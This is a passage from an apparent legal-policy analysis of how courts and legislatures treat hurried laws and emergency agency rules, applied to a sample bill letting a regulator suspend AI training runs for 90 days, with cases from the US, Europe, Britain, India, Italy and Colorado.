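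In *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom* (2013), a careful record helped the government. An animal rights group wanted to run a television advertisement, but British law banned all political advertising on television and radio. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled against a similar Swiss ban in 2001, but it upheld the British ban by nine votes to eight, giving considerable weight to the "exacting and pertinent reviews" by Parliament and the British courts. Several official bodies had studied whether a narrower ban would work, and Parliament had then passed the law without a dissenting vote.

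The dissenting judges in *Hirst* said that the court should not tell parliaments how to legislate. Those in *Animal Defenders* argued that the court still had to check the restriction itself, however careful the procedure. The second objection is stronger, because a silenced broadcaster loses just as much when parliament has considered the ban carefully. But when it is unclear whether a narrower ban would work, judges can reasonably trust a legislature that studied the question.

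British courts are more cautious because they may not question proceedings in Parliament. In *R (SC) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2021), Lord Reed said that judges may check whether Parliament considered an issue but should not assess how well it did so. Opponents of a hurried British law might therefore have to go to the European Court of Human Rights to find a court willing to criticize the debate.

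### Staged records and uncertain risks

Sponsors who know that judges will read the record can tailor it to them by inviting friendly witnesses and having lawyers draft findings that milder measures would not work. A court that rewards this encourages legislators to produce paperwork, and well-staffed legislatures will produce the most.

A fuller record has not always saved a law, though. In February 2011 the House of Commons debated prisoner voting for hours and voted 234 to 22 to keep the ban, but the Strasbourg court still found a violation in *Firth v United Kingdom* (2014). California had findings and committee reports for AB 2839, but they did not make up for the law's breadth. Findings also give challengers something to attack. If legislators write that monitoring cannot work, a developer can bring an engineer to testify that it does.

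AI laws face a harder problem, because the evidence may arrive too late. Nobody can prove beforehand that a particular training run will produce a dangerous model, so a legislature that waits for proof may not act until after a disaster. Under strict scrutiny, the government loses when the evidence is unclear. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law on violent video games because the studies did not show that the games caused harm. Scalia wrote that the state "bears the risk of uncertainty". This fits his opinion in *Sable*, where he did not require legislators to have considered the evidence but did require the government to have it in court.

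In *Turner* and the TikTok case, the courts allowed Congress to act on reasonable predictions. The D.C. Circuit wrote that the government "need not wait for a risk to materialize". But those cases involved content-neutral rules and, with TikTok, a foreign adversary. A state legislature regulating a domestic AI company could not expect as much latitude. It could still quickly write down what it knew, what it did not know, and why a milder measure seemed too risky in the meantime.

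Bar-Siman-Tov was also concerned that semiprocedural review lets judges decide which rights deserve more careful lawmaking. He argued that courts should not use it for flagrant violations of rights, where the law should be struck down however much the legislature deliberated.

### The sample bill's power to suspend training

In the United States, the thin record would matter only if a court thought that suspending a training run burdened free speech. The Supreme Court has not settled whether it does. In the TikTok case, the Court said it had no clear framework for laws that regulate non-expressive activity but disproportionately burden speakers, and it assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied.

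| How a court might see the suspension power | Level of scrutiny | Effect of the thin record |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on a dangerous industrial process | Minimal | Almost none |
| A content-neutral limit that also burdens speech | Intermediate | Serious, but the government can add evidence in court |
| A limit on what a model may say | Strict | Probably fatal |

The government would argue that training is a computation, no more expressive than running a factory. The developer would reply that the finished model produces text, so stopping its training is like seizing a printing press before the first edition. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. If the regulator may suspend training runs only because of dangers such as cyberattacks or loss of control, a court seems most likely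 to apply minimal or intermediate scrutiny. If the regulator could also suspend a run because the model might spread political falsehoods, the law would start to resemble AB 2839.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the recent incident and the 90-day limit would help the government. But unlike the officials in the TikTok case, it might not have tried anything milder first. A developer would ask why inspectors could not watch the run, why keeping the model off the internet would not be enough, and why the suspension should last 90 days instead of 30, and the government may well find no answers in the record of the two-hour hearing.

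Officials could supply the missing evidence later in sworn statements, as they did for TikTok, but they would probably have little time. Judge Mendez blocked AB 2839 fifteen days after it was signed, whereas the government in *Turner* had 18 months to improve its evidence. A developer could quickly seek an interim order to block the suspension, so the government would need most of its evidence by the time it ordered the suspension. It could draw on earlier hearings and agency investigations, as the House committee did to document its TikTok bill so quickly.

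A developer could rely on its right to property at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In *Lindheim v Norway* (2012), the court found that a law letting tenants extend cheap ground leases indefinitely violated the landowners' property rights. One reason was that it saw no sign that anyone had specifically assessed whether the law was fair to both sides. The sample bill has the same weakness, but a 90-day suspension is a much smaller burden than an indefinite lease, and the court gives governments wide latitude on economic policy. A British judge who found a violation could only declare the act incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, so the act and the suspension would stay in force.

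## Emergency rules made by governments and agencies

A government that will not wait nine days for the sample bill could try to suspend AI training without going through the legislature. In the United States, an agency would issue an emergency rule under an existing statute. In India and Italy, the cabinet can issue a decree that has the force of a statute for a limited time. These measures are faster than almost any bill, but courts overturn them more readily.

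### Why courts are stricter with agencies

An act of Congress only has to comply with the Constitution, but an agency rule also needs a statute that authorizes it, and judges decide whether the statute does. The enrolled-bill rule doesn't protect agencies, so a challenger can use an agency's files to prove that it skipped a required step.

Agencies must also give reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), a court must set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". A rule usually fails this test if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or drew a conclusion that its evidence doesn't support.

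The agency has to defend the rule with the reasons it gave at the time. Officials helped save the TikTok law with sworn statements they wrote for the lawsuit, but an agency usually can't repair a rule that way. In *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court blocked the first Trump administration from ending a program for immigrants who arrived as children. The justices refused to consider a fuller explanation that the homeland security secretary wrote nine months after the agency decided to end the program.

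The APA does not treat the president as an agency, so a presidential order does not have to meet these requirements, but it still needs legal authority. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither the Constitution nor any statute let him do it.

### Notice, comment and good cause

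An agency normally has to consult the public before it issues a binding rule. It publishes the proposal and its legal basis in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It then takes written comments, considers them, and publishes a final rule with an explanation. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later. An agency must follow the same steps to amend or repeal a rule.

The good cause exception lets an agency skip public comment if it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". "Unnecessary" covers minor changes that nobody would bother to comment on, so an emergency AI rule would have to rely on one of the other two grounds. The House committee that worked on the Administrative Procedure Act wrote that the exception was not an "escape clause", and courts read it narrowly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception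 to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025).

A serious threat to public safety can be good cause if the agency has evidence of it. After seven fatal helicopter accidents in nine months in Hawaii, the Federal Aviation Administration imposed safety rules there without taking comments first, and the Ninth Circuit allowed this in 1995. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court accepted that an expected surge in Covid-19 justified an immediate vaccination rule for staff at health facilities that receive federal money.

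Agencies lose when they only speculate or point out that the underlying statute is about safety. Courts want "something specific that illustrates a particular harm" from following the normal procedure. After an AI incident, a regulator could probably meet this standard by explaining what the model did and which similar models were in training. A general statement that AI is advancing quickly would not be enough.

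Delay also undermines a claim of good cause. Courts have rejected emergency rules from agencies that waited six to eight months, and in one case two years, to act, though the Supreme Court accepted two months of preparation in *Biden v. Missouri*. An agency that relied on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would struggle to justify skipping public comment in spring 2027, unless it could point to a newer danger.

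An agency can sometimes argue that announcing a rule in advance would cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. During the oil crisis of the 1970s, courts let the Federal Energy Administration change price controls without warning, because oil producers who expected a higher price would have held back supplies. But in 1992 the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar argument from the energy regulator, which had claimed that gas pipeline companies would rush to build before stricter permit rules took effect. The judges said that the regulator had no evidence of a rush, and that companies plan construction far in advance, whereas they can change a price overnight.

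AI training falls somewhere in between. A developer that learned of a coming suspension rule could add chips to finish sooner or move the work to a data center abroad, but a large run still takes weeks or months. The regulator would have its strongest argument if a run had three weeks left, because the run would finish during the comment period. If the regulator relied instead on a general fear that developers would hurry, it would face an objection that the Ninth Circuit raised in two asylum cases. The judges reasoned that almost any announced rule causes a temporary rush, so accepting that argument without strong evidence would remove most of the duty to consult.

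### Interim final rules

An agency that claims good cause often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and asks for comments afterward. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a study by Congress's audit office, found 116 interim final rules with large economic effects that agencies issued between January 2013 and January 2025 without first proposing them. Agencies cited good cause for 82. For most of the others, they relied on a different exemption in the APA or on a separate statute. For example, Congress told the Small Business Administration to skip prior comments on its pandemic loan rules.

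ACUS, a federal agency that advises on administrative procedure, recommended in 1983 that agencies take comments after issuing most emergency rules. It acknowledged that this is a weaker check than taking them beforehand, because an agency is less likely to reconsider its basic choices once it has made them. ACUS also noted that an agency sometimes cannot undo what a rule has done once it is in force. For example, a developer that lost 90 days of training to an emergency rule could not recover that time by commenting afterward.

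Taking comments after issuing a rule can nevertheless protect an agency in court. In *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), religious employers defended rules that exempted them from covering contraception in their health plans. Agencies had issued the exemptions as interim final rules, taken comments and then issued final versions. Lower courts had asked whether an agency in this position had kept an open mind. The Supreme Court rejected that test, treated the request for comments on the interim rules as equivalent to an ordinary proposal, and found any remaining procedural error harmless.

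The decision gives agencies a good reason to finish the process quickly. If a final rule replaces the interim one before the court decides the case, the court may also dismiss the procedural challenge as moot. But GAO found that agencies never issued a final version of 64 of the 116 interim rules. An agency that stops at the interim rule keeps it in force but doesn't get the protection of *Little Sisters*.

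If an agency had no good cause to skip public comment, a court will usually vacate the rule, which means canceling it for everyone. But if the agency skipped only the 30-day wait, two federal appeals courts have decided that the rule should take effect 30 days late. For a developer under a 90-day suspension, that could cancel the first month.

### Foreign affairs and export controls

The APA's procedures for public comment do not apply to rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. An agency might try to use this exemption for AI because of the rivalry with China. But almost any major technology rule affects other countries, and the Ninth Circuit has asked for evidence that public comments would have "definitely undesirable international consequences". Agencies rarely rely on the exemption for large rules, and GAO found it in only three of the 116.

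Export controls have a much broader exemption. The U.S. Code exempts most of what the Commerce Department does under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the APA's rules on public comment and judicial review. So Commerce doesn't need good cause to act immediately, and a company generally can't use the APA to argue that a control is arbitrary. The company can still bring a constitutional claim. It can also argue that Commerce plainly exceeded its powers, though the Supreme Court said in *NRC v. Texas* (2025) that such a claim is "essentially a Hail Mary pass".

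Export control is the federal government's fastest tool for restricting AI. The June 2026 controls on two Anthropic models took them offline even for Americans, although the Commerce Department has no general power to shut down an AI system.

Export law is less useful for stopping a training run, because it does not cover an American company that trains a model with American staff in an American data center and keeps the model in the country. However, the act treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export. If Commerce required a license for that, a developer with many foreign researchers might have to pause a run or continue without them.

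### The AI Diffusion Rule

Commerce's largest AI rule used this export power. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the AI Diffusion Rule. It limited how much computing power, in the form of advanced AI chips, companies could export to most countries. It also required licenses to export the weights of some of the most advanced closed models. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.)

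The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) as an interim final rule that took effect on 13 January. Companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, which was also the deadline for comments. The bureau said it delayed compliance because the rule placed new worldwide requirements on a fast-moving industry and because the 2018 act calls for export rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely".

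Companies therefore had four months to object before the main restrictions applied to them, longer than many agencies allow for an ordinary proposal. Unlike an ordinary proposal, the rule would become binding on 15 May unless the government stopped it, even if no one had read the comments. The official record of the rule lists 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

If the APA had applied, the four-month delay would have weakened a claim of good cause, because the bureau could have used the time to consult before issuing the rule. The bureau might have replied that buyers would stockpile chips in the meantime. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives this some support, as it said that exports from 1 January would count against each country's allocation. The export exemption meant that no judge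 had to decide whether that reason was good enough.

The bureau relied mainly on the 2018 act for its legal authority. The regulations it amended also cite the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) shows. The 2018 act was the stronger basis because Congress wrote it specifically to control exports of sensitive technology. A challenger could have argued that Congress never intended worldwide limits on ordinary commercial chips, but would have had to do so without relying on the APA.

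In the end the threat to the rule was political. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The announcement alone could not remove the regulation, and Commerce later told GAO that it had only started the rescission process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether Commerce should have sent the announcement to Congress. Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must submit new rules to Congress, which can vote to reject them. GAO agreed with Commerce that the planned rescission was not yet final. But according to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that the instruction not to enforce the rule was a rule too, and Commerce had never submitted it. The finding has little practical effect because the Act bars courts from reviewing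 whether agencies complied.

Commerce tried to complete the repeal of the Diffusion Rule in early 2026. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In a mid-year review, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) reported that Commerce had still not formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Exporters still faced a regulation that was legally in force but that the government had promised to ignore. The export exemption would have let Commerce repeal the rule as quickly as it had issued it, so the public comment process cannot explain the delay.

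### The limits of old emergency powers

Congress has not passed a law that lets the government halt AI training in an emergency, so officials would have to rely on a statute written for something else. The Supreme Court has become much less willing to allow this.

In November 2021 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ordered employers with at least 100 workers to require that their workers either get vaccinated against Covid-19 or take weekly tests and wear masks. The rule covered about 84 million people. OSHA issued it without first seeking public comments, under a statute that allows emergency standards when workers face "grave danger" from a new hazard. In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the Supreme Court blocked the rule by six votes to three. The majority held that OSHA may regulate workplace dangers, but that Covid-19 was mostly a danger of everyday life. It also found it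 significant that OSHA had never issued such a broad emergency rule.

On the same day, the Court upheld the health workers' rule in *Biden v. Missouri*. Both rules addressed the same pandemic, but the health secretary had long set safety conditions for hospitals that take federal money. These cases suggest that a serious emergency doesn't expand an agency's powers. OSHA could perhaps protect data center staff from a dangerous machine, but it could not suspend a training run on the grounds that the finished model might attack a bank.

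*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) made it harder for agencies to rely on broad readings of unclear statutes. Since 1984, courts had accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in a dispute over whether herring fishermen had to pay for government-required observers on their boats. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they still defer to agencies on facts and policy and respect discretion that Congress clearly granted.

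Before *Loper Bright* was decided in 2024, a regulator might have argued that an ambiguous phrase such as "hazardous product" could reasonably include an AI model in training. Now it would have to persuade a judge that this is the best reading. The Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling also settles how courts review good cause. Judges would decide what "impracticable" means but defer to an agency's reasonable findings about the danger. The effect on export controls is less clear, because the ruling relied on a part of the APA that does not apply to them.

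The Supreme Court set the most recent limit in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The act lets a president "regulate" importation in an emergency. The Court held 6–3 that this power does not include taxing imports. Congress had always granted tariff powers explicitly, and no president had used the act for tariffs in its almost 50 years.

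Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before accepting that it delegated a power of great economic or political importance. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined that part, so it is not binding precedent. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the act was enough to decide the case.

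The tariff ruling does not bar all uses of IEEPA for AI. The act lets a president "block" or "prohibit" certain transactions, and an order to stop something fits those words much better than a tariff does. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda* quoted the dissent's point that nobody disputed the president's power to impose "total embargoes" on a country's goods.

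Two other limits in IEEPA matter more for AI. The threat must come mainly from outside the United States, and the president may restrict only dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. IEEPA could cover a Chinese company that rents American computers to train a model, but it fits an American developer's own training run much less well. The government could point to the developer's foreign shareholders, but if that were enough, IEEPA would cover most large American companies.

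The act also protects the exchange of "informational materials". In 2020, two federal judges relied partly on this protection when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to restrict TikTok under IEEPA, which is one reason Congress later needed a new statute. A developer would probably argue that a language model's output deserves the same protection.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is another possible source of authority. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report very large training runs, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The act also lets a president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defense. A government could claim that these include computing power, but Congress wrote the act to get goods produced, and a court would be wary of letting a president use it to stop production.

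| Existing law | What it could do | Why it might not stop a domestic training run |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Restrict exports of chips, weights and technical knowledge | Work done entirely by Americans at home is not an export |
| IEEPA | Block dealings that involve foreign property | The threat and the property must be foreign |
| Defense Production Act | Gather information and allocate resources for defense | Its purpose is to increase production |
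| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Set emergency standards for workplaces | The main danger is to the public |

People affected by a rule with a weak legal basis do not always get quick relief. A federal appeals court blocked the OSHA rule one day after publication. Another court revived it in December, and the Supreme Court stopped it in January, about ten weeks after it was issued. But lower courts paused their own rulings against the tariffs, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court's decision (Congressional Research Service, 2026). By then, importers had paid some of them for about a year, though they could request refunds.

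### India's ordinances

In countries with decree systems, the constitution gives the executive a temporary power to legislate, so the government doesn't need to find that power in an old statute. Courts focus instead on whether there was an emergency and whether the government avoided the legislature for too long.

India's president, acting on the cabinet's advice, can issue an ordinance when at least one house of Parliament is not in session and circumstances require immediate action. State governors have a similar power. An ordinance has the same force as an act but expires six weeks after the legislature meets again. Since no more than six months may pass between sessions, an ordinance can last about seven and a half months at most.

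Some governments avoided that limit by issuing the same ordinance again each time it expired. The state of Bihar issued 256 ordinances between 1967 and 1981 and kept some in force for up to 14 years. The Supreme Court condemned this in 1986, but left an exception for legislatures that had too little time.

Bihar soon went back to reissuing ordinances. From 1989 to 1992 it took over 429 private Sanskrit schools through a series of ordinances, none of which it put before its legislature. When the last ordinance expired, the schools' staff claimed that they were still government employees. In *Krishna Kumar Singh v. State of Bihar* (2017), Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, writing for the majority of a seven-judge bench, called reissuing ordinances a "fraud on the Constitution" and held that a government must put every ordinance before the legislature. The staff lost, though they could keep the salaries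 they had already received.

Chandrachud also held that courts can review whether an ordinance was necessary. They ask whether the government had any relevant material and whether it acted for an improper purpose, but not whether the material was strong enough. The Indian government would almost certainly meet this low standard after a real AI incident. The ban on reissuing ordinances is more important, because the government must win a vote if it wants the measure to last.

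### Italy's decree-laws

The Italian constitution lets the government issue a decree-law in "extraordinary cases of necessity and urgency". The government must send it to Parliament the same day, and Parliament has 60 days to convert it into an ordinary law. If Parliament doesn't, the decree loses its effect retroactively.

Italian governments used to reissue expired decrees. In 1996 the Constitutional Court banned this unless there are new reasons for urgency. It has also held since the 1990s that a decree is invalid if it obviously wasn't urgent, and that Parliament can't fix this by converting the decree into law. In 2007 it struck down a converted decree on this ground for the first time. The government had put a provision about which criminal convictions disqualify local politicians in a decree mainly about local finances, without explaining why the provision was urgent.

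Italy's Parliament can amend a decree while converting it into law, but since 2012 the Constitutional Court has required the additions to relate to the decree's original subject. In the best-known example, Parliament was converting a December 2005 decree that included urgent measures for the Turin Winter Olympics when it added a major reform imposing the same penalties for cannabis as for heroin. The court struck down the reform in 2014 because it had nothing to do with the decree, but courts had already been sentencing people under it for eight years.

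The test resembles the germaneness rule in Hawaii and Pennsylvania, but for a different reason: Parliament fast-tracks a decree because it is urgent, and that urgency doesn't justify fast-tracking unrelated additions. Sponsors may still rewrite the urgent measure itself.

### The sample bill's suspension power as an emergency rule

If the US Commerce Department issued the sample bill's suspension power as an interim final rule nine days after the AI incident, its speed would help the rule in court, though it was a weakness in several of the courts that review legislation. A judge would probably accept that the agency had good cause to take comments later, because it acted promptly on a specific event. The 90-day limit would not be good cause by itself, but it could strengthen the case.

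Before the rule took effect, the agency would also need to write a good explanation of why milder measures would not work. Congress can leave that explanation to the government's lawyers. Nine days is probably long enough for experienced staff to write 20 careful pages.

Even excellent reasons for the rule would not make up for the missing legal authority. After *Loper Bright* and the tariff ruling, a judge would be unlikely to find a general power to halt domestic training in any of the statutes in the table. The rule would be far weaker than the same text passed by Congress, because an act of Congress needs no earlier statute to support it. If Congress passed the AI Kill Switch Act, that would remove the main objection to an emergency rule.

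An order against a named developer would also raise a due process issue, because the Constitution usually entitles a company to a hearing before the government stops its business. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), however, the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors halt dangerous mining at once, because the mine's owner could get a prompt hearing afterward. A suspension rule should likewise offer the developer a hearing within days, since one held in the third month of a 90-day suspension would be almost useless.

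The Indian government could issue the suspension power as an ordinance unless both houses of Parliament were in session. The ordinance could easily outlast a 90-day suspension, so the developer might lose all 90 days of training without any vote by legislators. In Italy, the incident would meet the urgency requirement, and Parliament could substitute a 40-page text during conversion if it still dealt with dangerous AI training. But the 60-day deadline for conversion would fall before the suspension ended. If Parliament missed it, the suspension would lose its legal basis retroactively, and the developer could resume training on day 61 and sue for its losses.

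## What happens to hurried laws afterwards

An Italian decree that Parliament fails to convert loses its effect automatically. When a legislature has passed a law improperly, judges can usually choose whether to cancel it from the beginning, block it for one plaintiff, or leave it in force while the legislature repairs it. But most hurried laws are never successfully challenged in court, and later legislators, ministers and regulators decide what happens to them.

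### What judges can do with an improperly made law

Outright annulment treats a law as if it had never existed. The EU's Court of Justice annulled outright the rule that trucks must return home every eight weeks. Annulment causes more trouble when people have relied on a law, for example by claiming a benefit. The EU treaty therefore lets the Court preserve some or all of an annulled law's effects. In 2006 the Court kept the cotton subsidies in place until the Council replaced them.

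Canada's Supreme Court went much further in 1985, when it ruled that nearly every statute in Manitoba was invalid because the province had passed its laws only in English since 1890, although the constitution required French as well. Striking them down at once would have left Manitoba almost without law, so the judges kept the statutes in force for as long as the province needed to translate and re-enact them. The case is a good answer to Justice Harlan's worry in 1892 that enforcing procedural rules would throw the law into chaos.

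South Africa's constitution lets judges suspend a declaration of invalidity so that Parliament can correct the defect. The abortion and traditional healers acts stayed in force for up to 18 months under such suspensions. The Constitutional Court was stricter with the land claims act, which stopped applying on the day of the judgment in 2016. By then people had lodged well over 100,000 claims under it. The judges preserved those claims, told officials to deal with older claims first, and gave Parliament two years to pass a new act.

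A court can also send a bill back to the stage where the process went wrong. Israel's High Court returned the apartment tax to the Finance Committee, so the Knesset would not have had to repeat the first reading. Colombia's Constitutional Court did much the same with the pension reform. With the financing law, it instead delayed the effect of its ruling for about eleven weeks, until the end of the year.

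American federal courts usually protect only the people who sue. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to block a policy for everyone when a narrower order would fully protect the plaintiffs. *Court Rules House Proxy Voting Unconstitutional in 9 to 8 Vote* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the order in the proxy-voting case blocks the pregnancy protections for Texas state employees. Employees of private companies in Texas keep those protections, at least until one of those companies makes the same argument in court. Anyone the government sues under the 2022 spending act in Texas, Louisiana or Mississippi can now argue that Congress never validly passed it.

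For a developer whose training run is under the sample bill's 90-day suspension, the remedy could matter as much as the verdict. A suspended declaration of invalidity would leave the run stopped while legislators redrafted the law. An American injunction would let the developer that sued resume training, but the regulator could still stop its competitors' runs until they sued too.

### When legislatures pass the same law again

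| Law | What the court did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| EU isoglucose quotas | Annulled them in 1980 | The Council reinstated them retroactively in 1981 |
| EU cotton subsidies | Annulled them in 2006 but kept them in force | The Council adopted a similar scheme in 2008 |
| South Africa's abortion and healers acts | Suspended the declaration of invalidity in 2006 | Parliament passed both again |
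| South Africa's land claims act | Struck it down in 2016 but protected existing claims | Parliament missed the two-year deadline |
| Israel's apartment tax | Returned it to committee in 2017 | The Knesset never passed it again |
| Kentucky's pension reform | Struck it down in 2018 | A special session ended without a new law |
| Colombia's financing law | Struck it down in 2019 with delayed effect | Congress passed a replacement that December |
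| Colombia's pension reform | Sent it back to the House in 2025 | The House approved it within two weeks |
| EU truck-return rule | Annulled it in 2024 | The Commission decided not to propose it again |

These prominent cases aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how often legislatures re-enact a law. They do suggest that re-enactment depends on whether the law still has enough support in the legislature. Colombia's government still had the votes for its tax law and needed the money. Kentucky's governor called legislators back within days of the ruling, but they went home about 24 hours later without passing anything.

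In the EU, restoring the annulled rule on the return of vehicles depended on the Commission, which had never wanted it. Parliament and the Council normally can't pass a law unless the Commission proposes one. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not reverse annulment of provision on return of vehicles* reported that the Commission planned no legislation to restore the rule.

Bar-Siman-Tov points out that a legislature can pass the same text again, which held for the cotton subsidies and Colombia's taxes. In Israel and Kentucky, however, the procedural rulings effectively ended the policies.

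Courts temporarily left four of these laws in force: the cotton scheme, the two South African health acts and Colombia's financing law. Legislatures replaced all four. A deadline may have pushed legislators to act. But judges are also more likely to preserve a law when losing it would hurt many people, and legislators have good reason to replace such a law anyway.

### Britain's fast-track laws since 1974

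British courts can't strike down a hurried act of Parliament, so what happens to it afterwards depends almost entirely on politics. The main study is the House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009), which listed well over 30 bills that governments had hurried through Parliament since 1974. One witness, the law professor David Miers, said such bills made up less than five percent of the total. These counts are rough, because the committee elsewhere described the list as covering only the previous 20 years, and it accepted that fast-tracking couldn't be clearly defined.

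The largest group of bills concerned the Northern Ireland peace process. The Northern Ireland Office had taken 13 through Parliament since 1995, often to keep a political deal from collapsing. Governments have continued to fast-track bills since the inquiry. The Institute for Government, a think tank, gives the example of the European Union (Future Relationship) Act 2020, which passed all its stages in one day. A bill normally waits about two weeks between its introduction and its first main debate.

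The Law Society, which represents solicitors, told the committee that rushed legislation is "invariably bad". But when the committee asked for examples of fast-track laws that had proved redundant or unworkable, the society's witness could name only the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991. John McEldowney, a law professor, conceded that it was hard to prove how scrutiny affects the quality of a law. Sir Joseph Pilling, who had run the Northern Ireland Office, thought its hurried bills had worked quite well, though he was partly judging his own department's work.

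Even the Dangerous Dogs Act is a poor test of haste. The House of Commons took it through all its main stages in one sitting, on a timetable that ran until four in the morning, but the House of Lords gave it the usual amount of time. The act banned pit bull terriers, and owners went to court over whether their dogs were of that type. Critics blamed the act's problems on poor drafting, while Kenneth Baker, the home secretary who had introduced it, blamed later amendments that weakened the rule requiring courts to have banned dogs destroyed. The act is still in force, and in 2023 ministers used it to ban another type of dog, the XL Bully.

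The committee's evidence points more clearly to a different problem, that emergency powers last too long or are used for other purposes. Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 after the Birmingham pub bombings. Its powers were supposed to lapse after six months unless renewed, but Parliament kept renewing them in one form or another and moved many of them into a permanent act in 2000. In 2008 the government used a power from the 2001 terrorism act to freeze the assets of Landsbanki, a failed Icelandic bank.

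Other powers stayed in force but went unused. After the Omagh bombing in 1998, Parliament took two days to pass a law that let courts treat a senior police officer's opinion as evidence that someone belonged to a terrorist group. A decade later, the chief prosecutor for England and Wales could find no prosecution there that had relied on it.

Some hurried laws served their purpose and were then replaced by laws passed more slowly. The Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008, which let the government nationalize the bank Northern Rock, passed in three days. Parliament replaced it the following year with an act that took much longer to pass.

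A late amendment to an ordinary bill did more obvious damage than most of these acts. In 2002 the government amended an asylum bill to deny support to destitute people who had not claimed asylum promptly. The Commons had less than 15 minutes to debate the new clause. Parliament's human rights committee warned that it was hard to see how officials could withhold support from someone destitute without violating that person's rights. After many lawsuits, the country's highest court found the clause unworkable for essentially the same reason. The sample bill's 40-page substitute carries a similar risk, because nobody would have time to notice such a problem or act on a warning.

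The committee thought that whether fast-tracking produces bad law could vary from case to case. It recommended more justification beforehand and an early review afterward. It had heard mainly from officials, academics and campaigners, and did not systematically compare the fast-tracked acts with slower ones.

### Studies of how long laws last

Political scientists have compared laws more systematically in the United States, but the best-known studies do not isolate the effect of speed. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan measured how long major federal laws lasted before Congress significantly amended them. They found that a law's stability depended partly on political conditions when Congress passed it, such as whether one party controlled both Congress and the presidency.

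Jordan Ragusa's *The Lifecycle of Public Policy* (2010) examined when Congress repealed landmark laws, or parts of them, between 1951 and 2006. *After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, tracked federal programs instead of laws and found that a program was more likely to end when the party balance in Congress had shifted since its creation.

None of these outcomes directly measures a law's quality. Congress may amend a law to correct a drafting error, or because the law is popular and members want to extend it. It may repeal a well-drafted law because a new majority dislikes the policy. Still, the studies suggest that the survival of an emergency AI law will depend heavily on who holds power later. A bill passed after a disaster may attract votes from both parties, and that support could protect it even if it is poorly drafted.

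### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. A senator introduced it on 10 April 2024, and the legislature passed it on 8 May, the last day of the session. Four weeks is quick for such a broad law, but not extreme in a state whose regular session lasts only 120 days. The text also drew on a bill that Connecticut's legislators had already debated. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado act with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

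Colorado legislators failed to agree on changes to the state's AI Act in spring 2025. That August, in a special session called mainly to deal with the budget, they postponed the act until 30 June 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI developer xAI sued over the act in April 2026. On 14 May, less than seven weeks before the new start date, the state repealed and replaced the act, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026).

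Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, described Colorado's replacement law as narrower and noted that the state had never implemented the original. The new law applies from 1 January 2027. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) described the revision more favorably, as a shift in focus from the technology itself to its effects on people.

The original act therefore lasted two years without protecting anyone, and no court had struck it down. The lawsuit may have added pressure at the end, but the governor had asked for changes on the day he signed the bill. Legislators may also have responded to business lobbying and to the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws. Those objections were mostly about what the act required, so a longer debate in 2024 might have produced a different law or none.

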